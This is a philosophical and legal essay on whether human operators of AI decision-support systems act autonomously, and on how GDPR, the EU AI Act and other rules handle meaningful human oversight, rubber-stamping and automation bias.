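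Jovchevski and colleagues say that trust must respond to errors only once they recur, so a sensible person need not abandon a good system after one mistake. Suppose a vendor gives a system's accuracy as 95 percent. An operator should then expect an average of one error in 20 cases. If the figure is right and errors are independent, six or more errors would occur only about once in 3,000 runs of 20 cases. An operator who saw six and trusted the system exactly as before would need to justify that trust.

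The argument therefore depends on a pattern of errors over time and cannot show that any single discharge lacked autonomy. Jovchevski and colleagues do not say how many errors are enough. Christman worried about a similar problem when he considered making good evidence a condition of freedom. Evidence comes in degrees, so any line between informed, free actions and uninformed, unfree ones would be hazy and perhaps arbitrary.

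The argument also depends on operators finding out about the errors. A radiologist who never hears what happened to discharged patients may keep trusting the system for years only because they lack feedback, even though they are able to revise their beliefs. When feedback does exist, the same standard applies to distrust. A doctor who saw the software fail in its first week and still dismisses it after a thousand correct labels is not revising their beliefs either.

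### Why a wrong choice can be autonomous

Under either argument, operators can make the wrong decision without losing autonomy. Procedural accounts are content-neutral, meaning no choice or value counts as non-autonomous in itself. Christman defends this partly by separating self-government from being right. He compares two people who commit similar wrongs, one deliberately and the other while obeying a hypnotist. The outcomes are equally bad, but the first person has a capacity to direct their own life that the second lacks. If autonomy required correct values, it would be hard to explain this difference between them.

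Disagreement about values gives him another reason. People still dispute whether morality is about maximising welfare or respecting rational choice, but they judge whether someone acted freely without settling that question. Similarly, one benefits official may care most about not accusing honest claimants, and another about stopping fraud. They may use the same fraud score differently, and an observer can see that both are governing themselves without deciding which of them is right.

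Content-neutrality is also meant to block paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that if freedom means following one's rational self, a ruler can coerce people in the name of their freedom. Christman replies that the danger disappears if autonomy requires only internal consistency. To justify interfering, the ruler would have to know better than the people themselves how their beliefs and desires fit together, which Christman considers practically impossible.

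This reply is weaker for operators than for people running their own lives. An employer whose software records a doctor's judgment before and after the cue may spot an inconsistency that the doctor has missed. When hospitals overrule doctors, they do so mostly to protect patients, which is not paternalism towards the doctor.

Some philosophers deny that governing oneself can be separated from governing oneself well. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* argues that self-government always depends on a capacity for good government, including substantive rational capabilities. In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen thinks the usual contrast between content-neutral and substantive accounts is confused. He argues that what matters in liberal societies is whether reasonable people could accept the values an account of autonomy implies. On that view, a requirement that doctors care about evidence might be acceptable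 even though it is not neutral.

### Choosing to defer

Content-neutral accounts rule out no particular choice, so an operator can autonomously decide to follow a machine, as the radiologist's reflective colleague did. Christman accepts that people may freely adopt strategies that limit their later choices. For example, a loan officer might study a year of defaults and decide to always follow the credit score. If they made that decision with a clear head, they can later apply the policy autonomously without thinking each case through.

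A habit of deferring to the score would qualify only if the officer can find out how they came to trust it and, knowing this, still accept that trust. The policy of deferring must also fit their other beliefs. An officer who knows that the score is unreliable for gig workers needs to make an exception for them or have a reason not to. The officer must also remain able to drop the policy, which in practice means knowing what results would count against it and having some chance of seeing them. An officer who demands less accuracy from the system than colleagues do may be unwise but is still self-governing, because the policy need not be the best available.

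It also matters why the officer came to prefer the policy. Christman contrasts a slave who stops wanting freedom because of the chains with a monk whose door is chained. Losing the desire for freedom does not make the slave freer. The monk loses nothing, because he already had no wish to leave his room. If the bank removes the override button after an officer has already decided to follow the score, the officer is like the monk. An officer who came to like the score because every override required an hour of paperwork is closer to the slave, and probably did not form the preference autonomously.

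Marilyn Friedman, another procedural theorist, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that someone who reflectively endorses a subservient role can be autonomous, but less so than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Her view would give us reason to consider an officer less autonomous if they defer because they believe their own judgment hardly matters, but much less reason if they defer because of the default figures.

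### Where the approval comes from

Identification theories face a regress. A caseworker may want the fraud score to guide their decisions but also have doubts about it, and it is unclear why the wish should represent the caseworker better than the doubts. Watson objects that higher-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them too. That identification would need a further endorsement, and so on.

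Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on work has decided that there are no further questions to ask about that wish. But people also stop asking questions because they are tired or in a hurry. A caseworker who has decided that the score needs no more thought may be wrong.

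*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes this structural reply from the procedural reply of Dworkin, Christman and others, who look at how the endorsement came about. Christman stops the regress by requiring that certain influences be absent when a person reflects. For example, the caseworker must not have been drugged or too distressed to think clearly. The absence of such influences is a fact about the circumstances, so it does not require another act of approval.

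Looking at the history of a person's desires also helps with cases of manipulation. Suppose a hypnotist gives someone a desire together with a wholehearted endorsement of it. On a purely structural view the person is autonomous, which strikes most people as wrong. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result. In a passage that *Moral Responsibility* quotes, he says the causes of people's identifications are irrelevant to whether they act freely. In his 1971 essay, he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and suggests both people may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Likewise, a vendor who misled an operator into wholehearted trust could be fully responsible for a wrong discharge without making the operator any less responsible.

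Historical theorists would ask how the vendor exerted its influence. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the fact that nobody is self-made, so outside influence alone cannot destroy autonomy. Some philosophers look for influences that bypass a person's control over their own mind. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes this control as the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values.

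This gives a rough way to tell good training from bad. A course engages radiologists' ability to assess the software if it shows them where the software fails and lets them test it against confirmed diagnoses, but not if it shows only successes and drills them to agree. Marketing is harder to classify, because an operator may think carefully about a misleading brochure. Christman does not require beliefs to be true, so the deceived operator can be minimally rational. But they fail his second condition if they would have resisted trusting the software had they known that the vendor left out poor results from other hospitals. Reputation can also create trust without a sales pitch. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which most participants, before seeing an automated aid perform, expected it to do much better than a human one.

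Even the historical test can miss deep conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Benson's objection about a student who has absorbed the fashion industry's ideas about beauty so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had understood how she acquired them. Christman can reply that conditioning undermines autonomy if it leaves a person unable to reflect clearly on it, but he admits to the artificial assumption that people's childhoods were not manipulative. A radiologist could be in the student's position if, since the first week of training, they have read every scan with the software's label already showing. They might sincerely approve of that training, judging it by standards of good practice they learned from it.

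## Oversight and consent as formal safeguards

Laws on automated decisions rely heavily on formal safeguards such as sign-off and a right to override. Some laws also require operators to have skills, information or authority, but a signature doesn't prove that they have any of these.

### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

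A bank could seemingly avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a loan officer approve each automated refusal. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, consider the wording insufficient because a person who rubber-stamps every output could satisfy it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use the title term to mean mentioning a human to make a system look safe without disclosing what the human does.

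Regulators and courts have made it harder for organisations to use token human review to avoid the rules on automated decisions. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic.

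The EU's highest court went further the same year in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This test is based on behaviour: how far the score determines the outcome, regardless of who signs the refusal. But it may not distinguish careful loan officers from careless ones. An officer who studies every file and agrees with an accurate score 95 percent of the time could appear to draw on it as strongly as one who follows it without reading the files.

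The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise text. On October 21, the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present wording of Article 22 therefore still applies.

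Some newer rules elsewhere define automated decisions partly by the quality of human involvement. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Under California's privacy regulations, approved in 2025, a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An operator with weak automation bias would fail the California test because they defer without looking at other evidence. One with strong automation bias could pass, since they look at that evidence before deferring.

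### What the AI Act requires of vendors and employers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for oversight between the vendor of a system (the "provider") and the institution that uses it (the "deployer"). Its oversight rules cover high-risk systems, including many medical devices and software that assesses job applicants, creditworthiness or benefit claims. The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it in any particular case, and stop it safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

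The table separates the steps that an auditor could tick off from the capacities that operators must have.

| Rule | Formal steps | Real capacities |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human takes part; in some cases the decision subject can demand human intervention | None in the wording; the 2018 guidelines add competence and authority |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An override and a stop procedure | Understanding of the system's limits, correct interpretation, awareness of over-reliance |
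| AI Act, Article 26 | Assigned overseers, stored logs, notice to workers | Competence, training, authority, support |
| California regulations | A human reviews the output before the decision | Ability to interpret the output, attention to other information, authority to change the decision |

Most of the resources in the right-hand column are epistemic, but authority is normative, and support could be either. These laws are therefore not purely procedural in the regulator's sense. But neither article of the AI Act specifies how much time an operator needs for each case, or whether operators should learn how their earlier cases turned out. A court might read both into "necessary support", but Article 26 also preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources.

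Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. The separate checks are meant to secure independent judgments as well as signatures. However, lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

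The duty concerning over-reliance is weaker than it looks, because it requires the vendor to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and being aware of a bias does not remove it. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and many followed the wrong ones anyway. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that the duty falls on vendors and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context includes workload, which the hospital sets and a warning in the vendor's manual does not change.

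Employers may also treat the required capacities as paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that when compliance teams are asked about their overseers' competence, training and authority, they point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that current rules assume people can oversee AI but provide no way for them to develop the ability. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Article 26 does mention training, but lawmakers have since relaxed the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Employers, who once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, now have to take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level.

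That change came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed Articles 14 and 26 without amending them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses such as lending, hiring and benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but vendors and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by August 2, 2030. A caseworker using an older fraud-scoring system could therefore wait almost four more years for these protections.

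### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux classify human roles by whether the process could produce a decision without the human. A human "in the loop" is necessary for the process to produce a decision. With a human "on the loop", the process produces decisions by default, but the human can prevent, modify or override them.

Suppose a benefits office holds every automated refusal until a caseworker approves it, then changes the software so that refusals take effect after two days unless a caseworker objects. On a traditional scale of automation, this is a one-step increase in the machine's authority. Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the caseworker has, from approving refusals before they can take effect to stopping refusals that would otherwise go ahead.

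The office also loses information. An approval is at least an act performed at a certain time, but when a caseworker does not object, the log looks the same whether they studied the refusal and agreed with it or were on holiday. Baum and Laux accept that watching without intervening does not change the particular decision, but they still value it because an attentive person would have stopped a bad one.

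They read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a person who can override or stop the system. They think the second requirement may protect people better. Under their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything takes part in each decision but does not meet this definition.

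The division between the two laws is not entirely clear-cut, since Article 14 explicitly covers systems that give recommendations for decisions people take, and those decisions cannot take effect without the operator. Baum and Laux therefore let one person both approve decisions and monitor the system. The radiologist must sign before a patient is discharged and is also supposed to notice when the software is failing. They warn that taking part in a process makes it harder to assess it critically, and suggest that someone independent also review patterns across many cases.

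An operator's position in the process does not show where their judgment came from, so Baum and Laux ask whether the operator could in principle have formed the same judgment independently. A judge who weighs a risk score against their own reading of the case could have done so. A clinician who has overseen an intensive-care warning system for years may have absorbed the software's criteria for danger, and may rely on them even when overriding an alert. That clinician resembles the radiologist who has never read a scan without a label, and counting their overrides would not reveal the problem.

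Wilson and colleagues reject the loop metaphor. It comes from control engineering, where sensors send the result of each action back to the controller. Decision systems usually lack this feedback. By that standard, a radiologist who must sign off on every discharge but never learns what happened to the patients afterwards is not in a loop.

### Meaningful oversight and symbolic gestures

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, and contrasts it with a procedural formality or "symbolic gesture". It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a means to override the system, the information to evaluate its output, the freedom to use the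 override, and intentions that fit the role.

An override button gives staff the authority to change an automated decision, but it doesn't ensure that they have the time, training or managerial support to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisors could formally change the category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), however, advisors had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

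Intentions were the main problem in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the figures differed. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to stop a wrong notice. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without reviewing them properly.

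The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. More training in how the software works would probably not have changed these results.

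Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants institutions to presume that the system is making the decisions and to organise oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided between custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Under the presumption, their formal authority would no longer be enough to show that a human had decided.

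The EDPS definition concerns results, so it matches neither account of autonomy. A doctor who reflects carefully, overrides a correct alert and harms the patient has acted autonomously on a procedural account, but has made the decision worse. The AI Act has a similar focus. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) observe in *Better together?* that scholars often justify oversight as a way to preserve human autonomy, whereas the Act says oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On that rationale, an operator's autonomy matters only insofar as it makes decisions safer or fairer.

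### What an operator's consent shows

Even if operators knew about a system and agreed to work with it, as an employer might argue, their consent may be limited. Suppose a benefits office tells its caseworkers that a fraud score will appear on their screens from Monday, and each of them clicks to accept the terms of use. They have agreed to use the software, but it is much less clear that they have agreed to trust the score over their own judgment or to take the blame when it is wrong. They have also not considered next year's version, in which the vendor may have lowered the threshold for calling a claim suspicious.

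If the alternative is dismissal, a manager can also learn almost nothing from the click about what a caseworker thinks of the score. This matters on a procedural account, which values consent mainly as a sign that a person endorses the arrangement. Suppose half of caseworkers welcome the score and half object to it, and that everyone who welcomes it accepts the terms, as do 95 percent of those who object. A manager who learns that a particular caseworker accepted should raise the probability that they welcome the score from 50 percent to only 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51 percent.

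The instruction to use the score may still be proper, since most employment contracts let employers choose tools without asking employees. Employers go wrong only if they present employees' compliance as evidence that they endorse the tool. European data protection authorities are similarly sceptical about employees' consent to the use of their personal data, because employees can seldom refuse without fearing the consequences.

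The AI Act does not require operators' consent, but it gives workers a right to information. Under Article 26, employers must tell workers' representatives and affected workers in advance that they "will be subject to" a high-risk system. This phrase fits a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software better than a caseworker who uses software to assess other people, so the right may not cover operators. A 2002 EU directive goes further by requiring employers in larger workplaces to consult workers' representatives, with the aim of reaching an agreement, on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised.

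Representatives can ask for the score's error rates, bargain over how many claims each person reviews in a day, and raise objections, all of which could put an individual caseworker's job at risk. On a substantive account, consultation may also support operators' standing, because an employer who asks them where the score fails treats their judgment as valuable. The EDPS wants workers' representatives and affected communities to take part when institutions design and introduce such systems.

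Consultation can also be symbolic. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

The public policy scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. His argument has five steps:

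1. Oversight policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore give little protection against flawed algorithms.
4. They nevertheless reassure the public, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to avoid accountability for the harm.
5. Oversight policies therefore help to legitimise tools that agencies should not be using.

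Experiments on automation bias support the second step. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. But people working with an AI can do worse than the better of the two alone and still catch some of the AI's mistakes. Human oversight therefore looks too unreliable to depend on, but the evidence does not show that it is useless.

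The fourth step is about politics, and experiments with operators cannot test it. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is a suggestive case. The EDPS reports that Watson's recommendations were sometimes unsafe or incorrect, and that its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, although many lacked the time or understanding to do so. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, found that EU policy documents promoted human control despite earlier research on its shortcomings. She warned that the idea would be harder to question once it defined legal rights and duties, as it now does in the AI Act.

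Green proposes to move the main burden from the operator to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A benefits office, for example, might have to give its caseworkers some deliberately wrong fraud scores and count how many they catch. If they caught few, the office could not justify using the tool by requiring a caseworker to sign off on its scores.

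The AI Act contains parts of this idea. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that should be registered in the EU database but isn't, and some institutions must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe the oversight measures, but nobody has to prove that they work, and no public vote follows.

Green's proposal has limits. It concerns government, so it would not reach a private bank or hospital. An agency could also write its justification carelessly. Even after the public had approved a tool, operators would still have to decide each case, and they would need the time, skill and authority to disagree with the tool.

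### What formal steps are good for

An inspector can check formal steps across many offices without judging anyone's state of mind. These checks are better at finding failures than at confirming success. A log of very rapid approvals is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, but slower approvals may also be rubber-stamped. The AI Act requires employers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a claimant who discovers a mistake later.

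Sign-off also assigns responsibility. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the law holds people liable so that victims receive compensation and others have a reason to take care. Software cannot pay compensation or be deterred by the prospect of paying it. If a doctor must confirm an AI diagnosis, a patient who is harmed at least knows whose decision to question.

Holding the doctor responsible is fair only if the doctor had some control over the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could hardly influence, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A Polish advisor whose manager had forbidden changes would be in this position if sued by a job seeker over a wrong category. Responsibility is therefore a good argument for sign-off where operators have the resources to disagree, but where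 they don't, it is a better argument for holding the institution responsible.

Human review also gives people a way to appeal decisions made about them. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student cares for siblings at home, and extends a deadline. A grading system that had only the marks could not have taken this into account. An appeal can help even when the original operator was careless, as long as the person who hears it has the time and authority to reconsider the decision.

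### "A human decides" in the Iran war

The dispute over AI-supported targeting in the 2026 war on Iran shows that having a human present does little to settle questions about oversight. The AI Act does not cover military systems, but the argument about oversight is the same. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the Maven system, made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

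Press reports citing US officials blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June.

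If Amodei is right about the final decision, no strike could go ahead without a person's approval. That does not establish whether the person could judge the target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target.

It is not publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or whether over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. To assess the human's part, an investigator would need to know what the approver saw on the screen, including whether it showed the age of the intelligence, and whether the warnings reached the approver. It would also matter whether the approver had time to check the target and could have refused without being punished. Amodei's statement is compatible with any answer to these questions.

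## Autonomy as competence and standing

Critics of procedural accounts think that an operator who reflects on a decision, approves of their own motives and signs the form may still lack autonomy. Their standard example is the Deferential Wife from *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 2012), in which Hill asked whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career, and he does not defer to her on other matters in return. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

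On Frankfurt's account, a woman appears to be autonomous if nobody forces her to serve and she seems content with that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many feminist philosophers resist this conclusion, because a society that expects women to serve can also lead them to approve of serving.

### The wife and the radiologist

Suppose a radiologist follows the software's label on every scan and is happy to do so. Like the Deferential Wife, the radiologist ranks their own judgment below another's, and may have learned to do so in a setting that rewarded it. But the radiologist defers on only one task. They may still argue with colleagues about treatment and run their own life as they please, whereas the wife defers about her friends, her home and her values.

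The radiologist's deference may also have good grounds. Biopsy results can show that the software reads certain nodules better than the radiologist does, but no evidence could show that a wife's interests matter less than her husband's. The radiologist's deference can also harm patients. Hill was puzzled that others seem to have no right to complain if a servile person sacrifices only their own interests. That puzzle doesn't arise here, because a patient whose cancer the radiologist misses does have a right to complain.

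Finally, the wife serves her husband's wishes. The software has no wishes of its own, but the people behind it do. Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, argues that a person is autonomous to the extent that others find it hard to subject that person to their wills. Suppose a vendor quietly raises the threshold for calling a nodule suspicious, to save hospitals the cost of follow-up scans. Radiologists who would object if they knew are serving the vendor's will, but those who would accept the change are not. But Garnett's account concerns whole lives, so it does not settle whether a particular decision to discharge a patient was autonomous.

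The comparison therefore shows only that a radiologist's being content to defer does not prove that the deference is autonomous. The radiologist may have much better reasons to defer than the wife does.

### Restricting what people can choose

Substantive theories differ in what they require beyond reflection. Strong ones restrict the content of autonomous choices, so that nobody can autonomously prefer slavery or subservience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hill holds that the Deferential Wife fails morally because she does not treat herself as an equal. Susan Babbitt thinks the wife acts against her objective interests, and that even full information and perfect reasoning might not change her mind, because servility has become part of who she is.

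In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) agrees with Christman that strong theories start from a picture of the autonomous life and then discount anyone who chooses a different one. This is a convincing objection to a ban on deferring to software. A caseworker who cares most about treating similar claimants alike might prefer a consistent score to their own discretion, and would be no less self-governing for doing so.

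The objection has less force against requirements that come with a professional role. A licensing body that expects radiologists to be able to read scans is not telling them how to live. Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that anyone can apply the idea of autonomy without making value judgments. In an example they borrow from Charles Taylor, having to stop at red lights hardly affects a person's autonomy, but a restriction on religious practice does. To explain the difference, even a defender of neutrality has to say which choices matter in a human life.

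### Normative competence and self-worth

Weak substantive theories leave people free to choose what they like but require certain abilities or attitudes. Paul Benson's early theory required normative competence, which means knowing and appreciating the standards that apply to an action and using them to assess the options. He allowed that a competent person can still choose badly. The radiologist who knew what spiculated edges mean was competent in this sense, unlike a trainee who has only learned to match the software's labels.

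Judging autonomy by competence requires deciding whose standards count. In a department where good practice means agreeing with the software, a trainee who always agrees with it meets the local standard perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about a student who judges herself by the fashion industry's ideas of beauty. Radiologists can partly avoid the problem because biopsies supply a standard independent of the department's habits. A caseworker deciding whether a claimant had a reasonable excuse for missing an appointment may have no such check.

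Benson revised his theory, partly because normative competence seemed to belong to moral responsibility more than to autonomy. His later example is an excitable, imaginative woman whose physician husband treats her temperament as a mental illness. She trusts him and the science he cites, and gradually loses confidence in herself. Benson holds that she can still reason well but is no longer autonomous, because she has lost her sense of self-worth. By this he means seeing oneself as competent to answer for one's conduct when others judge it by appropriate standards.

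The physician's wife resembles an operator more closely than Hill's example does, since she discounts her own judgment on what look like scientific grounds. But her husband was wrong, whereas the statistics that lower a radiologist's confidence may be right. Benson's definition allows for this, because a person can answer for a decision without being the most accurate judge available. A radiologist who says, "The software beats me on small nodules, so I rely on it for those," has lost some confidence in their accuracy but no self-worth in Benson's sense.

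### Power and recognition

Marina Oshana argues that autonomy depends entirely on conditions outside the mind. Autonomous people have actual power and authority over the important matters in their lives. The Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. Conversely, a newly released prisoner is autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison.

Two people with the same thoughts can therefore differ in autonomy. Khader describes Oshana's example of two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives in exactly the same way, though only one of them could leave. Similarly, two caseworkers might approve the same refusal for the same reasons, though only the first works in an office that lets staff change the outcome. Oshana's theory is about whole lives, so it does not imply that the second caseworker lacks autonomy in general. Applied only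 to the job, it implies that this caseworker lacks something that reflection cannot supply.

Natalie Stoljar argues, in later work that Khader discusses, that autonomous people must be able to go against oppressive norms without loss. A similar rule for operators should protect them from being penalized merely for disagreeing with a system. A direct equivalent, which would let them override the system without consequences, would be too generous, because a doctor who carelessly overrides a correct alert should face some consequence.

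Catriona Mackenzie combines several of these ideas in an account of autonomy with three dimensions: self-determination, self-governance and self-authorisation. Penczek (2024), in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*, divides these dimensions into seven conditions. The right-hand column below applies these conditions to operators.

| Dimension | Mackenzie's conditions | What an operator might need |
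|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Freedom; access to worthwhile opportunities | Permission to disagree; real alternatives, such as ordering another test |
| Self-governance | An authentic practical identity; the skills to live by it | Values of their own about the work; the skill to judge a case |
| Self-authorisation | Responsibility for one's reasons; positive attitudes to oneself; social recognition | Readiness to explain a decision; trust in their own judgment; colleagues who treat them as entitled to decide |

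Penczek argues that these conditions are not enough to assess a particular decision, which must also cohere with the person's practical identity. A radiologist could meet all seven conditions and still discharge one patient even though doing so conflicts with their core commitments as a doctor.

Seven conditions may also seem too many, since hardly anyone fully meets them all. One answer is to treat autonomy as a threshold. On Garnett's account, no single protective trait is necessary, and a person needs only enough of them in sufficient strength. A confident specialist might therefore need less recognition from colleagues than a trainee does. But this flexibility means that an auditor could not classify each operator as autonomous or not just by checking off the conditions in the table.

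Uma Narayan's standard is much less demanding. She would count any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person had a serious cognitive or emotional impairment or was literally coerced. This low standard suits her aim of limiting the state's interference in people's choices. It is less helpful here, because it would also count a caseworker who approves two hundred unopened claims as autonomous.

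### Answering for a decision

Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, defends a rival account on which autonomous people hold themselves answerable for the commitments that guide their actions. The account requires neither particular values nor good social conditions. It makes autonomy relational, because answerability involves being open to other people's demands for reasons. She also calls it formal, because it does not specify what those reasons must be.

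According to Westlund, deference undermines autonomy only when it goes very deep. A deeply deferential person treats every challenge as if it were meant for someone else. Suppose a colleague asks two radiologists why they discharged similar patients. One says the question is for the vendor. The other explains that the software has outperformed the department on nodules of that size, and admits to having worried about the edges. The second radiologist is answerable even if the colleague remains unconvinced.

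Christman suggests that answerability is just the competence to sift reasons properly. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential person may have that competence but never feel any obligation to use it. The first radiologist might be able to give an excellent explanation but see no reason to offer one.

Benson objects that the account cannot be purely formal, since it relies on some standard for when people owe each other an answer. Westlund responds that people can dispute this standard like any other. They need not believe in answerability, as long as they in fact hold themselves answerable. She concedes that severe self-doubt could destroy autonomy on almost any formal theory, and doubts that formal and weakly substantive accounts differ much.

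Answerability may also be too easy to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who have fully absorbed oppressive norms can often defend them with confidence. An operator who has memorised the vendor's accuracy figures could do the same. But Westlund also requires humility, meaning openness to the possibility that one cannot defend a commitment. A supervisor could test for this humility by raising a case that the figures do not cover, such as a gig worker's loan application, and seeing whether the operator reconsiders.

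### From deference to a missing attitude

Jovchevski and colleagues use a substantive account to explain what is wrong with strong automation bias. Their argument can take this form:

1. People act autonomously only if they regard themselves as a legitimate authority on the decision they are making.
2. Workplaces with decision-support systems distribute epistemic authority, or standing as a source of knowledge, in a way that favors the software.
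3. This distribution encourages operators to trust the software too much, and weakens the epistemic and normative resources they need to regard themselves as legitimate decision-makers.
4. Operators who follow a cue after attending to evidence against it thereby show that they do not regard themselves in this way.
5. They therefore do not act autonomously, even if their beliefs are consistent.

The first premise draws on Mackenzie's claim that people can sustain such a view of themselves only if others recognise them. The second and third rest on features of workplaces. People tend to see software as objective, it often outperforms them on routine tasks, and some employers make operators justify every disagreement with it. Operators may also lose skills and confidence they seldom use.

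Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 84 college students rated advice as more objective and rational when it was attributed to an expert system than when it was attributed to a human, even though the reasoning was identical. This shows that the label raised the standing of the advice, but not that it lowered the students' view of their own standing. People can recognize someone else's greater expertise without giving up their own authority to decide. For example, a judge can accept that a forensic scientist knows far more about DNA without doubting that the verdict belongs to the court.

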